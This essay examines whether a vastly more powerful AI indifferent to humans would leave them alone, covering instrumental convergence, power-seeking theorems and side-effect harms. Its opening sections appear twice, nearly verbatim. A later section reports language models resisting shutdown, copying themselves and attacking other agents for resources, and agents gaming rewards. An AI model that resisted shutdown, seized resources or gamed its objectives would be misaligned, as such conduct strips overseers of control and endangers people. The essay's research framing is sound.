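# Can humans rely on the indifference of a far more powerful AI?

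## What does it mean to rely on a powerful system's indifference?

A superintelligence usually means a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but researchers have argued since the 2000s about what would happen to people if someone did and the system had no interest in them. One common answer is that it would leave us alone, much as we leave alone most of the beetles in a forest, because a mind so far above ours would have better things to do. The opposing answer is that it would destroy us in the course of doing something else. Both sides call such a system "indifferent", but they don't always mean the same thing by it.

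Indifference, in the strict sense, means giving another's welfare no weight, for or against. For example, a man might be mowing a lawn with a frog in the grass. If he is hostile to frogs, he steers towards it. If he has slight concern for them, he steers around this one but wouldn't search the lawn for others first. If he is inattentive, he hasn't noticed the frog and would have stopped if he had. If he is indifferent, he sees the frog and keeps mowing in a straight line because that is the quickest way to finish.

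Suppose an agent ranks its options by G + w·H, where G is how well an option serves the agent's own ends, H is how well people fare under it, and w is the weight the agent gives to people. Hostility is a negative w, slight concern is a very small positive w, and indifference is w = 0. Inattention is a mistake about H, not a value of w, so information corrects it, but telling the indifferent mower about the frog changes nothing.

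When w is exactly zero, H drops out of the sum and the agent takes whichever option has the highest G. It would flatten a city to raise G by one part in a trillion, and would leave the city standing if flattening it lowered G by the same amount. A tiny positive w could reverse the first choice, so slight concern can lead to a very different outcome from indifference.

Relying on a powerful agent's indifference means betting that the options best for its own ends happen to be ones in which people live. Ordinary life is a poor guide to that bet. We are mostly safe among strangers on the street, but very little of that safety comes from their indifference. They are about as strong as we are and answer to the same police, and most of them would call an ambulance if we collapsed.

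### Goals, and the size of the gap

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Someone who wants to see her sister in Lisbon also wants a train ticket, but loses interest in the ticket if a friend offers her a lift. An indifferent agent could value people only as she values the ticket. A commenter on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that an AI with no final concern for people might still have instrumental reasons to keep them, such as trade or scientific interest. (Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which works on the risks of advanced AI.) But such instrumental reasons last only as long as people are useful.

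Saying that an AI "wants" something does not imply that it has feelings. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) borrows an example from the existential-risk scholar Olle Häggström, that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to strike its target. Torres was answering the science writer Michael Shermer, who had argued that fears of AI project human traits such as vengeance and aggression onto machines. Shermer drew on the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that intelligence is skill at finding means and is separate from goals. Pinker is right about that, and I think most people in the field would agree, but the same separation means that intelligence does not guarantee harmless goals.

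## What does it mean to rely on a powerful system's indifference?

A superintelligence usually means a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but researchers have argued since the 2000s about what would happen to people if one existed and had no interest in them. One common answer is that a mind so far above ours would have better things to do and would leave us alone, much as we leave most of the beetles in a forest alone. The opposing answer is that it would destroy us in the course of doing something else. Both sides use the word "indifferent", but they don't always mean the same thing by it.

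Indifference, in the strict sense, means giving another's welfare no weight, for or against. Suppose a man is mowing a lawn with a frog in the grass. If he is hostile to frogs, he steers towards it. If he is slightly concerned for them, he steers round this one but wouldn't search the lawn for others beforehand. If he is inattentive, he hasn't noticed the frog but would have stopped if he had. If he is indifferent, he sees the frog and keeps mowing in a straight line because that is the quickest way to finish.

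Suppose an agent ranks its options by G + w·H, where G is how well an option serves the agent's own goals, H is how well people fare under it, and w is the weight the agent gives to people. Hostility is a negative w, slight concern is a very small positive w, and indifference is w = 0. Inattention is a mistake about H rather than a value of w, so information corrects it, whereas telling the indifferent mower about the frog doesn't change what he does.

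When w is zero, H drops out of the sum and the agent takes the option with the highest G, however small the margin. It would flatten a city if doing so raised G by one part in a trillion, and leave the city standing if flattening it lowered G by the same amount. A tiny positive w could make the agent spare the city in the first case, so slight concern can lead to a very different outcome from indifference.

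To rely on a powerful agent's indifference is to bet that the options best for its own ends happen to be ones in which people live. Ordinary life is a poor guide to that bet. We count on the indifference of strangers every time we walk down a street, and it mostly works, but very little of our safety comes from that indifference. The strangers are about as strong as we are and answer to the same police, and most of them would call an ambulance if we collapsed.

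### Goals, and the size of the gap

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Someone who wants to see her sister in Lisbon also wants a train ticket, but loses interest in the ticket as soon as a friend offers her a lift. An indifferent agent could value people only instrumentally, as she values the ticket. That can work in people's favour, but only as long as they are useful. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote an essay called *But why would the AI kill us?* In the discussion under it, one commenter pointed out that an AI with no final concern for people might still have instrumental reasons to keep them, such as trade or science.

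Saying that an AI "wants" something does not imply that it has feelings. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, uses Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which needs no emotions to strike its target. Torres was answering the science writer Michael Shermer, who had argued that people who fear AI are projecting human traits such as vengefulness and belligerence onto machines. Shermer drew on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who defines intelligence as skill at finding means to a goal and treats the goal itself as a separate matter. Pinker's premise is hard to fault, but it means that intelligence brings no wish to protect people, as well as no wish to dominate them.

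That premise is called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. Some sceptics of the danger accept at least part of the thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied. Caplan (2016) found the wording too full of jargon to judge as a whole but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

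The power gap in question is so large that the stronger party gets its way even when the weaker resists. In Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking imagined machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. For speed alone, Torres gives a calculation in which a simulated human brain would do the work of an eight-year doctorate in under five minutes, a speed-up of more than 800,000 times. A fast thinker with no way to act on the world can be ignored, so Torres adds that the system could act through any electronic device within reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites. With a smaller gap the question changes, because a system that people can still switch off has to take them into account whatever its goals are.

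Present systems are less powerful than the argument assumes, though it is hard to say by how much. In October 2025 Soares, who thinks that building superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone, said on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that an AI trying to escape in a laboratory test "definitely isn't close to succeeding". The field changes a lot in a year, so his remark can't be taken to describe the systems of late 2026. But developers can still pause, retrain and shut down their strongest models, which they could not do to a system as powerful as the argument assumes.

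### Three ways to come to harm

An indifferent AI could harm people by taking what they need, by damaging it as a side effect, or by removing people as an obstacle. A farmer who has nothing against trees, fish or deer can harm them in the same three ways when he clears a wood. He fells the trees for timber, the loosened soil washes into the stream and kills the fish, and he shoots the deer because they eat his seedlings.

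Soares's essay gives an example of each. A machine could burn living things as fuel. If it instead builds a Dyson swarm, a very large set of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light, the Earth freezes, even if the machine has no use for anything on it. And people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could rival the first even if people could not.

These three dangers depend on different facts. Taking stops being a threat if collecting people's resources would use more than the system would gain. Damage as a side effect depends on how much the system builds and how close to people it builds, so it can harm people who own nothing the system wants. Removal depends on whether people can hinder the system, so a wider gap in power might help them by giving the system less reason to remove them. Anyone who relies on indifference needs to avoid all three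 dangers at once.

### From atoms to gorillas

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, in 2000. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, the institute's mission was to build safe advanced AI because of the enormous good it could do. Yudkowsky's best-known sentence on the risk from such AI is in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

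The sentence closes a passage about an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system using molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom. According to the passage, this would be fatal unless the AI took the effects on living things and people into account when choosing the rearrangement. The original claim was therefore conditional, but others have mostly left out the condition when repeating the line.

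Taken literally, the line is not very persuasive. All human bodies together make up roughly a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so a machine that needs atoms can find plenty elsewhere. Yudkowsky's challenge to Caplan had a better version, in which leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, a benefit the AI gives up. This version covers land and sunlight as well as bodies. It also fits the definition of indifference, because for an agent with w = 0 even a very small loss is decisive unless avoiding it would mean a larger one.

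Hawking described harm from AI as a side effect. In his example, someone running a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but will still flood an anthill in the valley. Tegmark quotes Hawking as saying, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Torres makes the same point with builders who clear ant colonies for a suburb, and attributes the harm to greater power and different goals.

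The anthill analogy shows that harm doesn't require hatred, which is a good answer to Shermer, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect. The ants in the valley drown while the ants on the next hill are fine, and we can't tell from the analogy which group we would be in. Torres goes much further, claiming that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours could cause human extinction. To support that claim, the analogy needs a further argument that the harm would reach everyone.

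Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses gorillas rather than ants in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas also accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have about as much future as humans choose to allow them. Russell calls the corresponding worry for people "the gorilla problem". Unlike the ant comparison, it includes the weaker party's role in creating the stronger one. It also describes disempowerment, the loss of control over one's own future, which can happen without anybody dying. Gorillas are a less clear example of indifference, though, because many humans care about them.

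Chapter 5 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses the hope that an AI would leave us alone because the universe is so big, according to *Resources for Chapter 5* on the book's website. The website's replies to such hopes rest largely on the claims that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. Another page, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, reprints a parable by Soares in which a newly superintelligent text predictor burns people and the biosphere for fuel on its way to other stars. It uses what it gains to stage endless puppet shows that satisfy some leftover of its training.

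A parable can make an outcome vivid without making it likely. *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a review from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, finds the stories in the book it reviews entertaining and plausible on their face. It adds that the book's claims are very hard to support because nobody knows whether or when superintelligence will come, or how it would work. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a confident forecast that such a system would leave people in peace.

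### What the claim is conditional on

Soares's essay argues that an AI that was "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy life on Earth. In the discussion below it, he acknowledges that this is not enough to show that AI will probably kill everyone. That conclusion also requires the premise that an AI is unlikely to care about people, which he argues for separately. One reason he sketched on Clearer Thinking is that developers have little ability to choose what these systems end up caring about, because they grow them through training instead of designing them piece by piece.

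The claim about indifference is therefore that people die if a system is wholly indifferent to them, is vastly more powerful than they are, and has goals that more resources would serve better. The essay puts the last condition in a parenthesis. A system whose only goal was to finish one modest calculation and then stop might be indifferent, immensely powerful and harmless. Whether many goals are limited in this way is a separate and substantial question.

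A person can accept the conditional and still reject the forecast. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came close to this in his reply to Soares's essay. He thought it possible that an AI with no concern for people would kill them for resources, but less likely than other causes of mass death, such as a war between AI systems in which each side is in a hurry. He also complained that the essay skipped what he saw as the crux, which was whether an AI would care about people even a tiny amount. Soares answered that this was a different topic.

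Soares seems right on the narrow point that someone who expects to survive because the AI will care a little is relying on concern, and has already conceded that indifference would not be enough. But his critics also had a point, because the essay also responds to readers who ask why the AI wouldn't just leave us alone. If sparing people takes few enough resources, even a weak instrumental reason might be enough for the AI to do it.

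Some people expect a wholly indifferent superintelligence to leave humans alone. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, predicts that advanced AIs will mostly ignore us. People who hold this view accept that an AI could be that powerful and care that little about us, but they think we would survive anyway.

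## Why would a system with no interest in people want what people need?

People need energy, water, land and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. A machine that calculates digits of pi runs on electricity, its chips take metal and water to make, and it has to release waste heat into its surroundings. Its needs overlap with ours even though it has no interest in us. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. If that is right, an indifferent system could have a motive to take things from people.

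### From a chess robot to a general claim

The best-known early version of the argument is about a robot that only plays chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that unless its designers take special precautions, even this robot would resist being switched off and would gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. He calls such tendencies drives, and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

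In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis. According to Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom's list of shared instrumental goals consists of self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

The chess robot illustrates the reasons for all of them. If somebody dismantles it, it wins no more games. If its owner reprograms it to prefer bridge, it stops winning at chess, so preventing the change serves its present goal. A cleverer robot plays better, and with better chips and more electricity it could search more moves before each turn. The same reasoning applies to other goals. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turned the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware.

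Philosophers dispute parts of the list. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. They may be right, but energy would be just as useful to an agent that let its goals drift.

A more general difficulty is that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that certain things would help most agents reach their goals to the claim that most agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow points out that a billion dollars might help him a good deal, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth above the time it would take. Whether an agent pursues something depends on the benefit, the chance of failure, and what the agent would have to give up.

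A common answer is that getting what people need has smaller drawbacks for a more capable system. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small for a superintelligence is assuming something about its desires. Gallow seems right about tasks a system might dislike, but less so about effort. A system that can build a power station in a week gives up less of its other work than one that needs ten years, whatever that work is.

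### Four rooms and a fork

Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a single room, and the right branch leads to a hall where the robot can pick any of three rooms. It will stay forever in whichever room it enters, and we know nothing about what it likes. To represent our ignorance, we draw each room's value independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the best. Three of them are on the right, so the robot should turn right three times in four.

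The room on the left can stand for being switched off, and the three on the right for things the robot could do if it kept running. The robot avoids being switched off three times in four only because there are more rooms on the right. It has no survival instinct and no dislike of the room on the left. With 99 rooms on the right, it would avoid being switched off 99 times in a hundred.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems that generalise this reasoning. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

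Their theorems don't assume independent draws. Instead, they cover every way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states. If the four rooms are worth 9, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign those values. The robot goes left in the six that put the 9 there, and right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, in a wide class of environments, at least as many shuffles favour the branch with more options as favour the other, so the larger branch is guaranteed at least half of them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise that guarantee to three-quarters in a toy environment where the agent can be shut down. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

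"Power" has an exact meaning in this work, which is the average ability to reach a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can collect under a reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose where it started, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. For an agent that cares about the long run, a choice between two states where it can stay gives 2/3 and a choice among three gives 3/4, since those are the averages of the best of two and the best of three random draws.

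It is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one route gives access to more end states than another, and so has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Under the other two-thirds, what the agent wants is already available on the less powerful route, so the extra options are a detour.

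### What the theorem assumes

The agent in these proofs acts optimally in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. The futures available after one action must include a copy of those available after the other. Real environments may have this symmetry only roughly. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. The tendency disappears at the opposite extreme, where γ = 0 and only the next state counts. With independently drawn values, the robot at the fork is then as likely to step left as right, because it considers only the next bit of corridor.

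Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. Learned behaviour is rarely optimal, but a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

For a forecast, the theorem's most important assumption is that "most" counts every shuffle of a reward function equally, as if training were equally likely to produce any of them. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but printed books are usually readable because nobody picks the letters at random. Developers don't pick goals at random either, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, though they add that it may still be hard to specify a goal that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. So the theorem is good evidence about what happens if training leaves a system's goals more or less arbitrary, but not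 much evidence about how arbitrary they will be.

### How much can we predict about an agent with unknown goals?

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw. He gives every complete way the world could go a random value, drawn independently of the others and with the same average. In any single decision between two acts, such as seizing the power grid or continuing to calculate pi, the superintelligence is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other.

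With more options or more stages, he finds three biases. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, because the expected value of a gamble averages over many random values and so stays near the middle, while a sure thing is more likely to come out at the very top or bottom. In one illustration with three acts, the agent chooses the most predictable about 38% of the time, against 33% and 29% for the others. In many simple decisions, it also leans towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave it more options later.

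The last of these is essentially the preference for the three rooms on the right. But Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive for survival or resources. He imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A preference for more choices later can favour the roulette. Getting rid of people also might not leave an agent with more choices, since other deliberating agents tend to force decisions on it. And an act can be more likely than each alternative but still unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

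The best reply to Gallow is that his random desires are too random. If every complete world-history gets its own independent value, nearly every resulting desire lacks a pattern and ranks some histories above others because of where a few grains of sand ended up. More energy doesn't generally help satisfy a desire like that. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, frames the convergence claim in terms of goals that have a compact description. A trained system's goals probably have some such pattern, like more profit or fewer errors, and more energy and computing power usually help with goals of that kind. Gallow could answer that we need evidence to know which patterns training produces, and he does end by calling for empirical work. But then his even odds aren't a forecast about real systems either.

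Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every distribution that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the wider position. If that position extends the range in every direction, an agent that prefers at least one outcome to another is practically certain to choose it. This argument applies fairly well to survival, since an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, and, with some idealisation, to all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power.

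But real options are seldom related so neatly. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost raises one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. For an agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, the veto has an expected value of 1 and the boost 5/6. For an agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, the veto has an expected value of 1/3 and the boost 1/2. Nobody can tell which option is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

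He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome at will) or something close to it. An agent with such power could choose any other option, so nearly any agent has reason to seek it, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. He thinks we may learn little from instrumental convergence in a world of many rivals, where none can hope for such power.

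That limits the thesis much less here than elsewhere, because anyone who relies on the indifference of a far more powerful system is already dealing with something close to Tarsney's exception. His result is more of a problem for predictions about the years before such a system exists. Tarsney also notes that precise odds may not matter much, since a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent sought power would be "more than enough to worry about".

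### Why wouldn't it stop short of catastrophe?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence of the instrumental convergence thesis supports a claim strong enough for catastrophe. The argument needs many agents to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control of their future. Showing that power would be useful, or that many agents would pursue some of it, isn't enough. For example, Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

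One defense of the stronger claim is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals their developers didn't intend. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system has to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about some other goal that it outweighs that concern. He accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. One agent in a simulated garden was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks that such examples depend on very simple systems, and that broad training on human text makes such errors less likely.

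Thorstad has scruples about robbing a bank, so in the notation of the previous section his w is well above zero. An agent with w = 0 has no scruples. Only the consequences for itself could deter it, and a powerful enough agent would have no police to fear. Thorstad's objection is a serious argument against the forecast that developers will build an indifferent system, but it offers much less reassurance to someone who accepts that the system is indifferent and hopes to be safe anyway.

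He also has three objections to the power-seeking theorem. One is that avoiding shutdown doesn't amount to seeking to disempower people. An agent whose goal is to save the whales would also avoid shutdown, and the theorem applies to it as much as to a dangerous agent.

Another uses a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single state of being switched off with a huge network of harmless states. The agent counts sheep in all of them and can never leave the network. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem's counting most agents should go there. If they would, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But a sophisticated agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and not go, in which case counting states doesn't tell us what such an agent will do.

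Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he might easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make it any more likely.

Dreamland seems to me the most damaging of the three, because it shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on counting states. The chess robot wants electricity because it can search more moves with it, and that is true however the states are divided. Thorstad leaves open how much electricity the robot would want, which depends on whether there is a point at which it has enough.

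### Goals that need very little

Some goals give an agent almost no reason to gather resources. Gallow's example is a system that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. The system doesn't hoard energy because that would delay the milk. This urgency protects people in the same way as a low γ does in the theorem. An agent's goal may also directly oppose growth. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, from a community site on rationality and AI, mentions the goals of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible.

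A goal can look modest and still be open-ended. Suppose a system wants exactly one hundred paperclips. After making them, it could still be wrong about the count, so it counts again, then builds a better instrument to check the counting. Every check slightly raises its chance of success. For an agent that gives people no weight, even a tiny gain is reason enough to act if nothing else it cares about suffers. Arbital's entry discusses convergent strategies using both the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed. Pressing the button takes very little energy, but guarding it against every conceivable accident could take a great deal.

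An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable can still be demanding. In Tarsney's analysis, such an agent still wants power to protect itself against the few outcomes it dislikes. To be undemanding, an agent has to stop trying at some point, for instance once it is 99% sure of success. Even that isn't quite enough, because if a plan that uses few resources and one that uses many both reach 99%, the agent could choose either. Goals are safer if they have a near deadline or penalize the use of resources.

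So the argument doesn't apply to a system whose goals are all bounded. How reassuring that is depends on whether developers build such systems, and commercial pressure seems to discourage it, since a firm that wants an AI to run its business for a year has no use for one that stops after an hour. Even one unbounded goal among many bounded ones is a problem. A system with ninety-nine modest aims and one that it could always serve better with more energy will meet the modest ones and use whatever energy is left on the other.

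### What language models have done without being asked

Present language models are not the idealised agents of these proofs, so their behaviour has to be tested. Thorstad ran a small test based on Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence whose goal is to cure cancer quickly, and which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he considered far from the best, to imagine itself a superintelligence with that sole aim. It proposed sensible research. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine would follow instructions literally even when the result is monstrous, though a model's statements about what it would do are weaker evidence than its actual behaviour.

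*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of test tasks designed to detect instrumental goals that nobody requested. The paper compares models such as OpenAI's o1, whose training directly rewards success at tasks, with models trained on human ratings of their answers. Its hypothesis was that the first group would show a stronger tendency to pursue such goals. In one reported case, a model given the task of making money went on to try to copy itself.

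*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) looked at survival. A model worked through a series of simple problems on a computer and learned partway through that the computer would shut down before the work was finished. The model could tamper with the shutdown mechanism. Several leading models of the time, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes did so even when instructed not to interfere, and in some conditions the rate reached 97%.

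It is less clear why they did it. The rates changed a good deal with the wording of the instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. They interpreted the models as resolving a conflict between two instructions, with no general wish to keep running. This interpretation is not entirely reassuring, because Omohundro's robot doesn't wish to keep running for its own sake either, and resists only because it can't win games once it is switched off. Still, the finding suggests that a clear instruction could counteract the tendency in models of that generation.

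In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents into a simulated world without telling them to survive. The agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather resources, share them, reproduce or attack one another. They reproduced and shared when resources were plentiful, but when resources were extremely scarce, some killed others for energy, and the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases. In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure, and the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33% when the route led through lethal poison.

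These results show that language models can seek resources and protect themselves without being asked to, but they don't show that the cause is the one the theory describes. A model trained on thousands of stories about survival may fight for food in a simulated famine because that is how such stories go, without working out that energy serves its goals. Abandoning the treasure to stay alive counts against a purely instrumental explanation, since the agents had no other task to stay alive for. The models are from 2025, and later ones may do more of this or less.

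### Wanting the same things

The agents in the simulation shared when resources were plentiful and killed when they were scarce. Seeking resources endangers others only under certain conditions, which the formal work on power-seeking hardly addresses. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power disempowers anyone else.

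Tarsney uses a pizza order to show that one party's power need not come at another's expense. Suppose everyone at the table likes mushrooms and green peppers, but would defer to anyone who proposed a different topping. Each person then has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Power becomes something to fight over when people want different things and won't give way. People would presumably not give way over their food supply, so the remaining question is whether an indifferent system would want it.

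A system with no interest in people might still want the resources they depend on, for different purposes. It would have little use for fertile soil, but flat, sunny farmland is also a good place for solar panels. Fresh water can cool data centres as well as irrigate crops. People need oxygen to live, but it corrodes metal, and a machine that wanted to remove it would be no safer for them than one that wanted to use it.

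The AI would also have to gain more than it lost by taking those resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* models an agent that moves resources among separate regions of its world. Tarsney points out that the model assumes particular rules for how resources in one period produce more in the next. Nobody has set those rules in advance in the real world. The AI's losses would also include any damage from people who fight back.

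People aren't necessarily safe just because the system can do better elsewhere, for example in space. Suppose someone picking blackberries by a path finds better bushes over the hill. If she has all day and thick gloves, she picks both. She leaves the ones by the path if she has time for only one lot, or if the thorns are more trouble than the fruit is worth.

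## How does pursuing one goal damage what the goal leaves out?

A walker who wants nothing that grows on a hill can still flatten the blackberry bushes as she crosses it. She does this damage as a side effect, because the quickest path runs through the bushes and she doesn't consider them when choosing it.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gives a general reason to expect this damage from machines. If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may hate the result. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

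Suppose software plans a courier's day, and its only objective is to deliver the parcels as fast as possible. The objective doesn't mention the driver's lunch break, and cutting the break leaves more time for deliveries, so the software cuts it to nothing. For the same reason, it has the driver go as fast as the van's engine allows. But the van stays blue, because repainting it wouldn't speed up deliveries. A variable that the objective leaves out is therefore pushed to an extreme only when doing so helps achieve the objective.

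### A budget of 100

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents the point as a theorem. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes that people value, and more of each is better. Once the world reaches its physical limits, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. People can change the world only through a robot, and they give it an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then raises its score on that objective as far as it can.

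In a simple example, a budget of 100 units is split equally among food, housing, medicine and clean air. Welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts, so doubling any good adds the same amount to welfare, however much people already have. The robot's objective includes only the first three goods, and clean air cannot fall below 1 unit. The robot moves 24 of the 25 units out of clean air and raises each of the other goods from 25 to 33.

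Welfare falls by about 2.4, from 12.88 to 10.49. The robot wastes none of the budget, yet people end up only as well off as they would be with a budget of 55 split equally. Most of the loss comes from the last part of the cut in clean air. Going from 25 to 10 lowers welfare by 0.37, and going from 10 to 1 lowers it by another 2.0. If the floor were lower, each further tenfold cut would lower welfare by about 2.3 more, so the total loss could grow without limit.

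Early results can be misleading. If clean air starts at 70 and the other goods at 10 each, welfare starts at 11.16, and the robot raises it until all four goods stand at 25. The robot then keeps going, and welfare ends up below 11.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two the designers told the recommender to optimise, total utility eventually fell.

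### What the theorem requires

The first result is that if the robot's changes settle down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could give up a little of it to gain a little of something it was told to increase, so its changes wouldn't have settled yet. The harm can be small. In the example, welfare falls by only 0.03 when the floor for clean air is 20.

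Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that for any level of welfare, however low, the robot will end up below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true for every incomplete objective and every method of pursuing it if and only if moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Roughly, this condition holds if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources needed to provide it, as people get more of it.

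The designers in this model are trying to help people but leave something out of the goal. An indifferent system, with w = 0 in the earlier notation, leaves out human welfare altogether. The short proof applies to it too, because it hasn't finished optimizing while it can still trade something of ours for a little more of what it is pursuing.

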